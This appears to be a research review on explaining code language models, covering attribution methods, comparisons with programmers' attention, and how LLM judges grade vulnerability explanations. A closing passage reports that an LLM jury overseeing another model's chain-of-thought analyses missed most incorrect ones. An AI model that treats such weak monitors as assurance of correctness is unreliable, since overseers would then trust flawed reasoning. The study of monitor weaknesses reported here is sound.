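*XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways LIME, SHAP and BreakDown can disagree about a prediction. They can select different metrics, rank the same metrics differently, or disagree about whether a metric raises or lowers the risk of a defect. The last is the most serious for a developer because it leads to opposite advice.

In one of Jiarpakdee and colleagues' own examples, LIME and BreakDown disagreed about the same model's prediction for the same file, NotifyBuilder.java. LIME treated the small number of major developers as strong evidence against a defect, while BreakDown treated the number of major developers as the strongest evidence for one, adding 0.11 to the probability.

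Both explanations could be right, because LIME compares the file with similar ones and BreakDown starts from the average file. If metrics interact, having few major developers might raise the risk compared with the average file but lower it compared with similar files. A developer who sees only a bar chart can't tell which comparison it shows.

Merging the three explanations into one, as Roy and colleagues do, spares developers the contradiction but doesn't show which explainer was right.

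An explanation is easy to check directly when the predictor uses only a couple of dozen metrics. One can change the number of major developers in NotifyBuilder.java from two to three and rerun the model with everything else unchanged. If the predicted risk rises, LIME's explanation was right about that change. Repeating the test with the values found in similar files would show whether the effect depends on the other metrics. A developer could then see the actual effect of each change instead of choosing between two charts.

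## Attributions for models that write or summarise code

Deletion tests on a vulnerability detector measure the change in a single score, but a model that writes code returns a whole program. If deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the program, the evaluator has to decide how different the two programs are, and every attribution score depends on that decision.

### Measuring a change in the output

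One option is to keep the original program and measure how likely the model is to write it after the change to the prompt. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the log probability is a sum over the tokens:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) uses this score to explain models that turn building rules into Python scripts. The score requires access to token probabilities and shows only how a word affected the chance of one exact script, not what the model would have written without that word.

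The alternative is to run the model again on the altered prompt and compare the new program with the original. This works with any commercial model, but the result depends on the similarity measure. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that sorts names in descending order and uses descriptive variable names. Removing the word "descending" might make the model drop only `reverse=True`, whereas removing the request for descriptive names might make it rename every variable without changing what the program does. A measure that compares text would then rate the naming request as more important, while one that compares outputs on the same test inputs would rate "descending" as more important.

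*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts deletion and retention tests to generated text and notes that a model can still write plausible text from memory when sentences are removed. Deleting a sentence may therefore have little effect even if the model normally uses it.

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, which also complicates attribution. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used integrated gradients to explain a language model's answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. The tokens the model had already written received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the question mattered little. When Nguyen held the written tokens fixed and divided the attribution among the prompt tokens only,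 nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Explaining a token's log probability instead of its probability also reordered the prompt tokens, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.47.

### Summing token scores

Language models often split a name into several tokens, so `readFile` might become `read` and `File`. Some explainers score the effect of each input token on each output token, and these scores have to be combined before a programmer can use them. In this invented example, a model's summary of a Java method contains the words "reads" and "file".

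| Input token | Effect on "reads" | Effect on "file" | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| `File` | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| `close` | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Adding the absolute values for the two parts of `readFile` gives a score of 0.70, which ranks it above `close`. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.35, which ranks it below `close`. Adding the signed values gives 0.30, which also ranks it below `close`, because one part has a positive value and the other a negative one, so they partly cancel out.

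Li, McMillan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, took absolute values and then averaged, which would put `close` first. In symbols, if $v_{i,o}$ is the effect of input token $i$ on output token $o$, a name made up of $n$ tokens gets

$$V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{o}|v_{i,o}|$$

They report similar results without the absolute values.

### FeatureSHAP

FeatureSHAP, which *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* introduced in December 2025, avoids this step by scoring larger pieces of the input directly:

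1. It splits the input into features. For code generation, GPT-4.1-mini cuts the task description into phrases without changing any words. For code summarisation, a parser separates the function's declaration and its top-level statements.
2. It removes different combinations of features and runs the target model on each altered input.
3. It compares each new output with the original. For code, it uses CodeBLEU, which compares word sequences, syntax trees and data flow. For summaries, it uses BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words as a language model represents them.
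4. It calculates Shapley values from the similarity scores, and the resulting attributions add up to 1.

A prompt of 200 tokens might have only eight features, which reduces the possible combinations from $2^{200}$ to 256. However, the researchers acknowledge that the target model may not divide the input the same way.

#### The test with irrelevant sentences

To test FeatureSHAP, the researchers inserted nonsense sentences into prompts, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves by sonar. They kept only the cases in which the model's output did not change, so the inserted sentence was known to be irrelevant. Its share of the attribution, called the noise score, should be close to zero.

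The target models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (2024) and GPT-4.1-nano (2025). They wrote code for tasks from BigCodeBench and summarised Python functions from CodeSearchNet. FeatureSHAP's mean noise score was between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random attributions.

In a harder version, the inserted feature came from another task in the same benchmark. The researchers added a second baseline, in which GPT-5-mini estimated the importance of each feature from the prompt, the output and the list of features. The table shows the mean noise scores for this version.

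| Task | Target model | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.009 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
| Code generation | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Code generation | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Code generation | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.163 |
| Code summarisation | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.163 |
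| Code summarisation | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.180 |
| Code summarisation | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.166 |
| Code summarisation | GPT-4.1-nano | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.190 |

FeatureSHAP's median was zero in all eight rows, and paired tests favoured it over GPT-5-mini in six of them. But GPT-5-mini had a lower mean in three rows, even without access to the target model. The researchers point out that GPT-5-mini can spot the inserted feature simply because the feature doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

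They present these results as evidence of higher fidelity, but the test is too easy to show that. The inserted features were of about average length, so an explainer that always gave all the credit to the longest feature would usually pass too. The researchers themselves say that low scores for irrelevant features are necessary but not sufficient.

The test is also partly circular, because it includes a case only if the output is the same with and without the inserted feature, and FeatureSHAP assigns credit by removing features and comparing outputs. The researchers report a sampling ratio of 0, which would mean removing only one feature at a time and would almost guarantee a noise score of zero. But they also describe calculating exact Shapley values, which use every combination of features. In that case, the comparison between the full prompt and the prompt without the inserted feature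 would determine only an eighth of that feature's Shapley value in a prompt with eight features.

The discarded cases, in which inserting a nonsense sentence changed the generated program, could have provided a better test. They were the majority, since at most 395 of roughly 990 code-generation prompts still produced exactly the same program. A faithful explainer should assign the inserted sentence higher attribution the more it changes the program. A deletion test with a random baseline would check the rest of the ranking.

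#### The survey

The researchers also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven people working in industry. Each person rated FeatureSHAP's highlights for six outputs of GPT-4.1-nano. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness, but the median for faithfulness was 3 on one code-generation example.

To assess faithfulness, participants rated whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones behind the output. They saw only the input, the output and the highlights, so they could judge whether the highlights looked reasonable but not whether the model had relied on those parts. They also had no highlights from another explainer for comparison. One participant worried about accepting code that did the highlighted things well while overlooking the rest. Another said they would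 rewrite the prompt if they saw little emphasis on a requirement.

### Words that programmers consider important

Researchers can compare explanations with words that people have already marked as important, instead of asking people to rate the explanations. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, did this for 1,138 Python tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks. Two of the researchers independently marked the words they considered essential for solving each task, then resolved their disagreements. On average, they marked seven of the 29.6 words in a task description. Most of the marked words were properties such as "first" or "all", operations such as "sort", or conditions.

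Kou and colleagues compared these words with the results of 12 attribution methods on six models from 2021 to 2023: GPT-J, CodeParrot, InCoder, PolyCoder, CodeGen and GPT-4. One of the methods, BERT masking, replaces a word with one that the language model BERT predicts. The target model then writes the program again, and the change in the program's text determines the word's score. Only BERT masking and SHAP work on GPT-4, whose internals are not public.

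The first measure of agreement was the overlap between the marked words and the method's $K$ highest-scoring tokens, with partial credit for partial matches. The second was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If the people and the method disagree about four words in a description and chance would produce eight disagreements, alpha is 0.5. The table shows averages for the five models other than GPT-4.

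| Method | F1, top 5 | Alpha, top 5 | F1, top 10 | Alpha, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT masking | 45.7% | 0.27 | 51.4% | 0.26 |
| Gradient times input, while writing code | 38.3% | 0.22 | 47.9% | 0.31 |
| Last-layer attention, while writing code | 30.9% | 0.10 | 47.2% | 0.27 |
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.11 | 41.5% | 0.18 |

Kou and colleagues conclude that the models' attention is consistently misaligned with that of programmers. They include no random ranking, but the precision figures give some idea of what it would score, since a random ranking has the same expected precision at any cutoff. SHAP's precision for CodeGen was 33.0% for the top five tokens, 32.9% for the top ten and 33.0% for the top 20, and it was nearly as flat for the other models. SHAP's highest-ranked tokens were therefore hardly more likely to be marked than its lower-ranked ones. BERT masking's precision for CodeGen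 fell from 51.8% to 36.8%, as one would expect if it ranked marked tokens higher.

Yet in a separate study, 22 students preferred SHAP. They saw explanations of CodeGen's programs for eight tasks and rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each method matched their own attention. SHAP averaged 5.13, gradient times input 4.59 and a method based on attention weights 3.62. The study didn't include BERT masking. After seeing the explanations, 14 of the 22 students still said they lacked trust in the model.

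#### Can the attributions explain errors?

Kou and colleagues also examined 211 wrong programs and judged that attributions from BERT masking could explain 57 of them (27%). For example, one task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen wrote a function that required at least one "b", and none of the highest-scoring words in the task description came from the phrase "followed by zero or more".

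In 25 of the 57 cases, however, the model attended to the right word but misused it. When a task asked for the $n$th Bell number, "bell" was among the highest-scoring words, but the program calculated a factorial. That leaves 32 errors, or 15% of the sample, in which the model apparently overlooked something important. Kou and colleagues didn't check how often the model had the same gaps in attention when it wrote correct programs, so we can't tell whether the gaps caused the errors.

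The attributions could explain 31% of CodeGen's errors but only three of GPT-4's 39 (8%). This could be because GPT-4 processes prompts differently, as Kou and colleagues suggest. It could also be because GPT-4 can infer a replaced word from the rest of the description, so replacing any one word has little effect.

### Eye tracking and code summaries

People may not know which words they rely on, so Li and colleagues used eye-tracking recordings to measure where programmers looked. In the recordings, 27 programmers each read 24 or 25 Java methods, from a total of 68, and wrote a summary of each. For every name or other element in the code, Li and colleagues calculated how often and for how long the programmers' eyes rested on it.

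They then used SHAP to explain the summaries that six models wrote for the same methods: NCS (a small transformer from 2020), StarCoder and Code Llama (both from 2023), GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with and without example summaries. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between the programmers' gaze and the SHAP scores.

No model's scores correlated significantly with gaze on more than 22% of the methods. The significant correlations were often around 0.5 or −0.5, and their averages for each model ranged from −0.33 to 0.01. Giving GPT-3.5 human-written example summaries didn't bring its SHAP scores closer to the programmers' gaze. SHAP gave more weight than the programmers did to comments, return values and literals, and less to method calls.

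Li and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be a poor measure of what the models use, or that the models may process code differently from people. Any two models' SHAP scores correlated significantly on about 85% of the methods, so the scores were not just noise. This could be because the models rely on similar parts of the code, or because SHAP favours certain kinds of tokens whatever the model does. Running SHAP on a model with random weights would help distinguish these explanations. Measuring how closely one programmer's gaze matches another's would also be useful, since this limits how much agreement one could expect from any explainer.

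Closer agreement with the programmers' gaze wasn't significantly correlated with better summaries either (−0.13 for accuracy and 0.13 for completeness). But the analysis used only the methods where gaze and SHAP were significantly correlated. The reported p-values imply about 48 cases across all six models, too few to rule out a weak relationship.

### Bug reports and program repair

*How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?* (Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues, 2026) extends these comparisons to program repair. It tests three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B) on 319 real Python and Java bugs, with prompts that contain the faulty function and the bug report. As in FeatureSHAP, it removes sections of the report, has the model write a new patch and measures the change with CodeBLEU.

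In successful repairs, a larger share of the attribution went to the bug description. For two of the models, a significantly smaller share went to software version information. This may partly reflect how the shares are calculated, because they add up to 100% within each report. All the reports had a description, but only 98 had a version section. If a report has only a description, the description gets 100% whatever the model does.

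A finer analysis of Qwen3-32B removed one sentence or code snippet at a time. For 64 of the 319 bugs, no single removal changed the patch, so the sentences and snippets could not be ranked.

Four experienced developers also marked the most important sections and phrases in 100 of the reports. Closer agreement between their marks and the attributions for Qwen3-32B was significantly associated with successful repairs. This differs from the result for code summaries, but the tasks, models and measures of human attention differ too. Even a strong association would only indicate when the model is likely to succeed and would not show whether the attributions are accurate.

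### Does agreement with people make an explanation better?

Kou and colleagues conclude that the models don't reason about tasks as programmers do, but recommend BERT masking because its results best match programmers' marks. These positions are hard to reconcile. If a model relies on different words than a programmer does, a faithful explanation should differ from the programmer's marks, and the method that matches them best may misrepresent the model most.

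Each HumanEval prompt includes the name of the function to be written, such as `has_close_elements`. A model trained on the benchmark might write the correct function from the name alone. A faithful explanation would then attribute the code almost entirely to the name, and would agree poorly with programmers who had marked words in the description. A method that ignored the model and highlighted words such as "closer" and "threshold" would agree well with them. Deleting the description and running the model again would show which explanation was right.

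The benchmark's results also suggest that a model's agreement with programmers is a poor indicator of how many tasks it can solve. CodeParrot solved under 4% of the tasks, yet its last-layer attention while reading the task agreed with programmers more than any other combination of model and method, with an F1 of 61% for the top ten tokens. GPT-4 solved 67% but had the lowest agreement of the six models under BERT masking.

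Human marks are still useful for choosing which words to test, though they can't replace the test. If a task could equally well ask for ascending or descending order, and the model reliably follows the instruction, then the word that gives the order must affect the output. A programmer would mark that word, and an explanation that left it out would be wrong. This argument works only for words that the model couldn't guess from the rest of the prompt. An evaluator can test the word's effect directly by replacing "descending" with "ascending" in the prompt and running the program the model then writes.

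Some researchers now train models to attend to code as people do. *Enhancing Code LLM Training with Programmer Attention* (2025) uses eye-tracking data to fine-tune code models, and *CogAdapt* (2026) cites two 2026 systems, EyeMulator and ScanCoder, that also learn from human attention. Su and McMillan (2026), in *Predicting Human Visual Attention on Words in Source Code*, trained a model's attention weights to match how long programmers look at each word. They argue that models don't naturally match human gaze in specialised tasks such as reading code. Such training may well improve models, but it makes agreement with human gaze even weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the attention weights were trained to match it.

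### Concepts from inside the model

FeatureSHAP's features are pieces of the input that make sense to a programmer. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for concepts in the model's internal representations. Their method, CoCoA, sorts tokens into 350 clusters by how CodeBERT represents them in context. One cluster might contain comparison operators and another mathematical functions such as `abs` and `max`.

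To explain a prediction, CoCoA uses integrated gradients to find the most important tokens. A small classifier then assigns each token to a cluster, and a language model describes what the tokens in that cluster have in common. This can resolve ambiguities that remain when a token is only highlighted. For instance, `<` can be a comparison, part of a Java type or the start of a PHP block, and the other tokens in its cluster show which of these uses CodeBERT's representation of it resembles.

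Three researchers with experience in programming languages judged these explanations for a version of CodeBERT that identifies the language of a piece of code. They found that the most important token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases. In another 37.0%, the token was not enough but the cluster helped. Neither helped in the remaining 38.7%. The researchers agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58 for the question about tokens and 0.53 for the one about clusters.

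These ratings may be too generous because the annotators saw the model's prediction and a generated explanation of whether the cluster helped. The prompt for that explanation named the programming language and asked whether the cluster helped predict it, which encourages a plausible justification. The ratings also don't show that the model used the concept. One could test this by replacing `<` with another comparison operator, such as `>`. If the model relied on the general concept of comparison, its prediction should hardly change.

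The clusters are only moderately stable. When Sharma and colleagues renamed variables and clustered the tokens again, matching clusters had an average overlap of about 0.67. Randomly reordering statements lowered it to 0.53.

The task was also much simpler than writing or summarising code, since the model only had to choose one of a few languages. Sharma and colleagues also used CoCoA on a model that detects compilation errors, but found the attributions unstable.

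## Written explanations from language models

A language model that checks code for vulnerabilities usually returns a verdict and a few paragraphs of reasons. These paragraphs don't contain scores that an evaluator can compare with labelled lines, so the evaluator has to decide which parts of the text must be right. The same response can pass or fail depending on that decision.

### From word overlap to the full reasoning path

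The easiest way to evaluate a model's explanation is to compare its words with those of a reference explanation. ROUGE measures the share of the reference's words or phrases that appear in the model's explanation. BLEU measures the share of the model's phrases, one to four words long, that appear in the reference.

Suppose the reference is "the function dereferences fc.messages without checking for null". A report that names the wrong pointer, "the function dereferences nntp_data without checking for null", shares seven of the reference's eight words. It scores 0.88 on ROUGE for single words and 0.50 on BLEU. A correct report in different words, "a zero length makes the allocation return null, which the loop then reads", scores 0.25 on ROUGE and 0 on BLEU.

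Sun and colleagues explain the design of their benchmark, ChainVul, using a real function, `nntp_fetch_headers`, in which two pointers could be null. On line 5, the function calls a helper, `mutt_mem_calloc`, to allocate memory for `fc.messages`. If the requested length is zero, the helper returns a null pointer, and lines 9 and 12 then use `fc.messages` without checking it. The fix adds a check after line 5. But line 12 also uses `nntp_data`, which could be null for a different reason, and the fix doesn't address that.

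The table shows how three reports on this function score under stricter and looser rules. The overflow report is an invented false alarm. The reference path runs from the allocation to where the program uses the pointer.

| What must be right | `nntp_data` may be null on line 12 | Buffer overflow on line 12 | Right flaw, traced backwards from line 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a flaw | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
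| Location | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Category | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
| Root cause | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Full reasoning path | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The report about `nntp_data` gets false credit under the first three rules because the flaw it describes is in the same function, on the same line and of the same type as the actual flaw. Requiring the full reasoning path is too strict, since a developer can start from either end of the path and find the same flaw. Requiring a matching location can also be too strict if the labels come from the fix, because a correct report might place the fault in `mutt_mem_calloc`, which the fix didn't change.

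Only the root-cause rule gives the right result for all three. Applying it also takes the most judgement, so researchers usually leave the decision to an LLM judge, a language model that compares the report with a reference.

### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged the function `get_conn_text` as vulnerable, but its explanation attributed the flaw to a `sprintf` call, so a developer who trusted it would have changed the wrong line. The actual flaw was an out-of-bounds read at a `strncpy` call that the explanation described as good practice.

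Lu and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tested ten models on the 114 human-verified vulnerabilities in their dataset, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version, and used GPT-5's root-cause descriptions as references. They gave the models each function with related code, such as its callers and type definitions. In one prompt they asked only whether the code was vulnerable, and in the other they also named the type of weakness to look for.

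GPT-5 then judged whether each stated cause matched the reference. A correct verdict on vulnerable code counted as a miss if the cause was wrong. The rule for fixed code was more lenient. An answer that still called the code vulnerable could count as correct if it identified the fix or raised a different concern.

#### What the 30.3% includes

Lu and colleagues report that 30.3% of correct verdicts (725 of 2,394) were based on wrong reasoning. The share was 34.6% with the basic prompt and 26.1% when the prompt named the weakness.

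The 30.3% is a share of all correct verdicts (725 of 2,394), so it isn't the chance that a correct alarm names the wrong cause. Some of those verdicts must be about fixed code, because ten models with two prompts produced only 2,280 answers about vulnerable code. A correct "safe" verdict has no flaw to explain, and the scoring rules don't require any particular reasoning for it. If all 725 errors were in correct alarms, the chance of a wrong cause would be higher than 30.3%.

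The share of correct alarms with the wrong cause was much higher for weak models. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so this share was at least 87%.

The verdicts were also poor. The models were right in 2,394 of 4,560 cases (52.5%), when flipping a coin would have given 50%. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which seldom come with the right cause.

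The stronger models, such as Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores of about 60% to 65% when only the verdict was scored, but between 29% and 50% when the cause also had to be right.

#### Vulnerable and fixed pairs

Even the best models reasoned correctly about both the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function in fewer than 30% of pairs. This figure doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model that has identified a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time, because it is a share of all pairs, not just those where the model found the vulnerability. If a model explained 45% of the vulnerable versions correctly and got both versions right in 28% of pairs, it would understand the fix in 62% of the cases where it found the vulnerability.

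#### Edits that keep the meaning

To test whether the models' reasoning depended on superficial features, Lu and colleagues rewrote 100 programs from the Juliet test suite. They renamed variables, inserted code that never runs and made other changes that preserve behaviour, without changing the lines that contain the root cause. Two of the researchers checked that each program still behaved the same way. The table gives each model's reasoning F1 before and after the rewriting, in percent.

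| Model | Basic prompt | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 → 14 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 → 19 | 44 → 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 → 9 | 20 → 13 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50 → 12 | 67 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52 → 12 | 69 → 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40 → 24 | 51 → 58 |
| QwQ-32B | 89 → 72 | 89 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75 → 58 | 87 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 → 23 | 96 → 80 |
| Grok 4 | 69 → 24 | 93 → 73 |
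| Average | 53 → 27 | 62 → 48 |

Scores fell by an average of 26.7 and 14.5 percentage points, and with the basic prompt the models lost half of their score. Lu and colleagues attribute the whole loss to superficial features, but some of it may have occurred because the inserted code makes programs longer and harder for anyone to follow. The researchers also removed comments such as `FLAW` and renamed functions that gave away the answer. If the original programs still had those hints when the models read them, the drop also includes the effect of removing them.

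#### What went wrong, and how often the judge did

Lu and colleagues also read 400 answers and sorted the errors into 12 types. Most errors were misreadings of the code or faulty reasoning, such as ignoring a check that ruled out the flaw. Invented variables and functions were less common, so confirming that everything named in an answer exists would miss most of the errors.

Human reviewers also checked the GPT-5 judge on the same 400 answers. They disagreed with 9% of the 200 mismatch labels and 1.5% of the 200 match labels. If these error rates also hold for answers with correct verdicts, the share of those answers with wrong reasoning falls from 30.3% to about 29%.

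The correction could be larger. About three-quarters of the judge's 2,846 mismatches came with a wrong verdict, where the cause is usually easy to reject. If all its false mismatches came with correct verdicts, the true share would be about 21%. Testing the judge separately on correct verdicts would show whether the correction should be larger.

#### Training a model to show its steps

Lu and colleagues' DAGVUL method trains a model to write its reasoning as a graph in which each step names the earlier steps it depends on. A program can then check that every line of argument starts from facts in the code and reaches a conclusion. This check catches unsupported steps, but a graph that passes can still contain a false claim, so training also rewards agreement with the reference.

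DAGVUL, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way, was tested on 114 other code samples, half of them vulnerable. Its reasoning F1 was 78.9% when the prompt named the weakness, compared with 76.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with similar examples in its prompt. Both models explained 43 of the 57 vulnerabilities correctly, so the difference comes entirely from false alarms, of which DAGVUL had nine and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 13. Two coding agents that could search the repository, Claude Code and Codex, scored 78.5% and 81.4% with the basic prompt.

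### Matching a root cause chain

ChainVul, from November 2026, replaces the reference paragraph with a more precise structure. A root cause chain is a pair $(\Lambda,\Phi)$. The set $\Lambda$ contains key statements, which the flaw cannot occur without, and supporting statements, which connect them. The set $\Phi$ contains the conditions that trigger the flaw. For `nntp_fetch_headers`, there are three conditions:

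1. `mutt_mem_calloc` returns a null pointer.
2. Line 5 stores that pointer in `fc.messages`.
3. Line 9 or line 12 uses `fc.messages`.

The chain leaves out conditions that matter on only one route to the flaw. A report may describe the conditions in any order, but it must cover all of them and cite every key statement. The report about `nntp_data` fails because it names a different pointer.

The rule about key statements can be too strict. Sun and colleagues list both line 9 and line 12 as key statements, although using the pointer on either line is enough to crash the program. Taken literally, the rule would reject a correct report that mentions only line 9.

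#### How good the references are

ChainVul has 1,000 C and C++ vulnerabilities. GPT-5.3-codex extracted the chains by reading the linked reports and repeatedly searching the code with a static analysis tool. Three people independently marked the key statements for 100 vulnerabilities. The extracted chains contained 87.8% of these statements on average, and 98 of the 100 had correct triggering conditions.

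Coverage measures how many key statements the chains missed, but not how many unnecessary ones they included. Unnecessary statements could cause correct reports to fail. A comparison of extraction models suggests that the choice of statements is less certain than the cause. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted chains for the same vulnerabilities, the three models' descriptions of the flaw agreed in about 94% to 96% of cases, but their sets of key statements had pairwise F1 scores of only 68% to 74%.

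#### The gain in matching accuracy

Sun and colleagues had people judge 400 reports from four models, then compared their judgements with two automatic methods. One accepted every report. The other used GPT-5.5 to compare each report with the chain. The table also includes a third method that rejects every report, and its accuracy follows from the first column.

| Model that wrote the reports | Accept all | Reject all | Match the chain |
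|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 42% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 44% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 65% | 73% |

Sun and colleagues put the gain at around 30%, though the average in the table is 25 percentage points. Even that overstates the improvement, because accepting every report is a very weak baseline when most reports are wrong. Matching the chain gains only about 13 points over whichever works better for each model, accepting every report or rejecting every report.

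The judge still made a mistake on 22% to 34% of reports. The ranking of the four models stayed the same when human judgements replaced the judge's, so the method may be good enough to compare models that differ clearly. It is much less suitable for deciding whether to trust a particular report.

#### Results for models and agents

Some wrong explanations come from missing code, since all four models did better when they received the code that the chain identified as relevant instead of only the code that the fix had changed. For vulnerabilities where the two sets of code differed, F1 rose by 7.5 to 13.0 points. Paired accuracy, which requires a model to report the flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the fixed one, rose by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

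Missing code was less of a problem for the two agents, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, which could search the whole repository. They had read 87% of the key statements even for vulnerabilities they failed to report, compared with 96% for those they reported. They usually missed a vulnerability because they failed to recognise the flaw in code they had read.

When both were given the same relevant code, an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without reasoning scored 11.7 F1 points higher than the model alone. Using an agent with GPT-5.5 lowered the scores slightly.

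These scores don't penalise every false alarm. A vulnerability counts as found if at least one report matches it, and reports about other flaws have no effect. A model could list 50 possible problems in each function and get full credit for including the right one, although a developer would have to read all 50.

### Newer models and weaker judges

More recent models still often give wrong causes. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) had two security experts review four models' answers about 64 functions with use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released. The models also judged the fixed versions of these functions. The first column below is derived from the paper's reported accuracy and false-alarm rates.

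| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Named use-after-free | Flagged the fixed version | Flagged both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 16% | 49% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56% | 13% | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64% | 13% | 46% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 66% | 3% | 74% | 58% |

GPT-5.5 flagged more than two-thirds of the vulnerable functions but named the right type of flaw in only about one in six. Part of the failure may come from the test, which gave the models little beyond the functions themselves, and that often isn't enough to confirm a vulnerability.

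The paper's abstract says that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed results support this only for Claude Sonnet 5, if at all. It cited outside knowledge, such as a known vulnerability, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of these claims were wrong. It also relied on unverifiable assumptions about other code in 34% of its answers. If no answer had both problems, up to about 61% of its answers could be affected. For the other three models, the same calculation gives at most 28%.

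*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports a less pessimistic result. People rated explanations from 0 to 2 for correctness and comprehensiveness, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.94, Gemini 3 Flash 1.88 and GPT-5 Mini 1.85. The paper concludes that models that are better at detecting vulnerabilities are also better at explaining them. These ratings aren't directly comparable with the share of causes that match a reference, because a reader can give a coherent explanation full marks without noticing that it describes the wrong flaw.

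#### Planting errors to test a judge

Hu and colleagues also tested judges without needing people to label errors. Their tool, VERA, makes a model record its reasoning in fixed fields, such as which pointers it tracked and when the program allocated or released their memory. They then planted errors in these records, for example by deleting a step or reversing the verdict, and checked whether three LLM judges detected them. The table shows the share of planted errors each judge found in records about use-after-free flaws, followed by how often it reported that type of error when a different one was planted.

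| Planted error | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or missing step | 16% / 2% | 73% / 35% | 100% / 0% |
| Memory changes in the wrong order | 0% / 9% | 62% / 26% | 100% / 0% |
| Unsupported assumption | 34% / 5% | 32% / 11% | 96% / 9% |
| Reliance on code that never runs | 35% / 0% | 22% / 1% | 100% / 22% |
| Verdict that contradicts the analysis | 100% / 0% | 75% / 9% | 100% / 19% |

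One judge's error rate is a poor predictor of another's. The paper attributes Mistral Large's high scores to a tendency to flag too much, but that can't explain its scores in the first two rows, where it had no false alarms.

VERA's programmed checks found every planted error of some types, partly because the researchers designed the errors to match the checks. In unaltered records, VERA found a contradiction between analysis and verdict in 64% of those with correct verdicts and 59% of those with wrong ones. Hu and colleagues take the similar rates as evidence that models are often right for the wrong reasons, but the contradictions might also arise because models fill in a complicated form inconsistently.

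The comparison with ordinary prose has a similar weakness. The paper reports that a judge reading free-form explanations missed 87% of the errors that VERA found. But VERA examined the structured record, while the judge examined a separate explanation of the same function, which may not have contained the same error.

#### A jury with the answer in front of it

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1) vote on whether another model's analysis of code was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury received the code, the analysis and the reference answer. Human reviewers had found 34 incorrect analyses among those from three open models, and the jury labelled only four of the 34 as incorrect.

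In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a model's analysis claiming that null characters inside a string would make `strlen` underestimate the space that `strcpy` and `strcat` need. All three functions stop at the same null character, so the claimed overflow cannot happen this way.

The jury's accuracy on analyses by DeepSeek-14B was 42%, while labelling every analysis as correct would have given 53%. The jury agreed only slightly with the human labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.15, while a second expert with the same information reached 0.56. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote code for each part of the claimed flaw, it accepted almost nothing.

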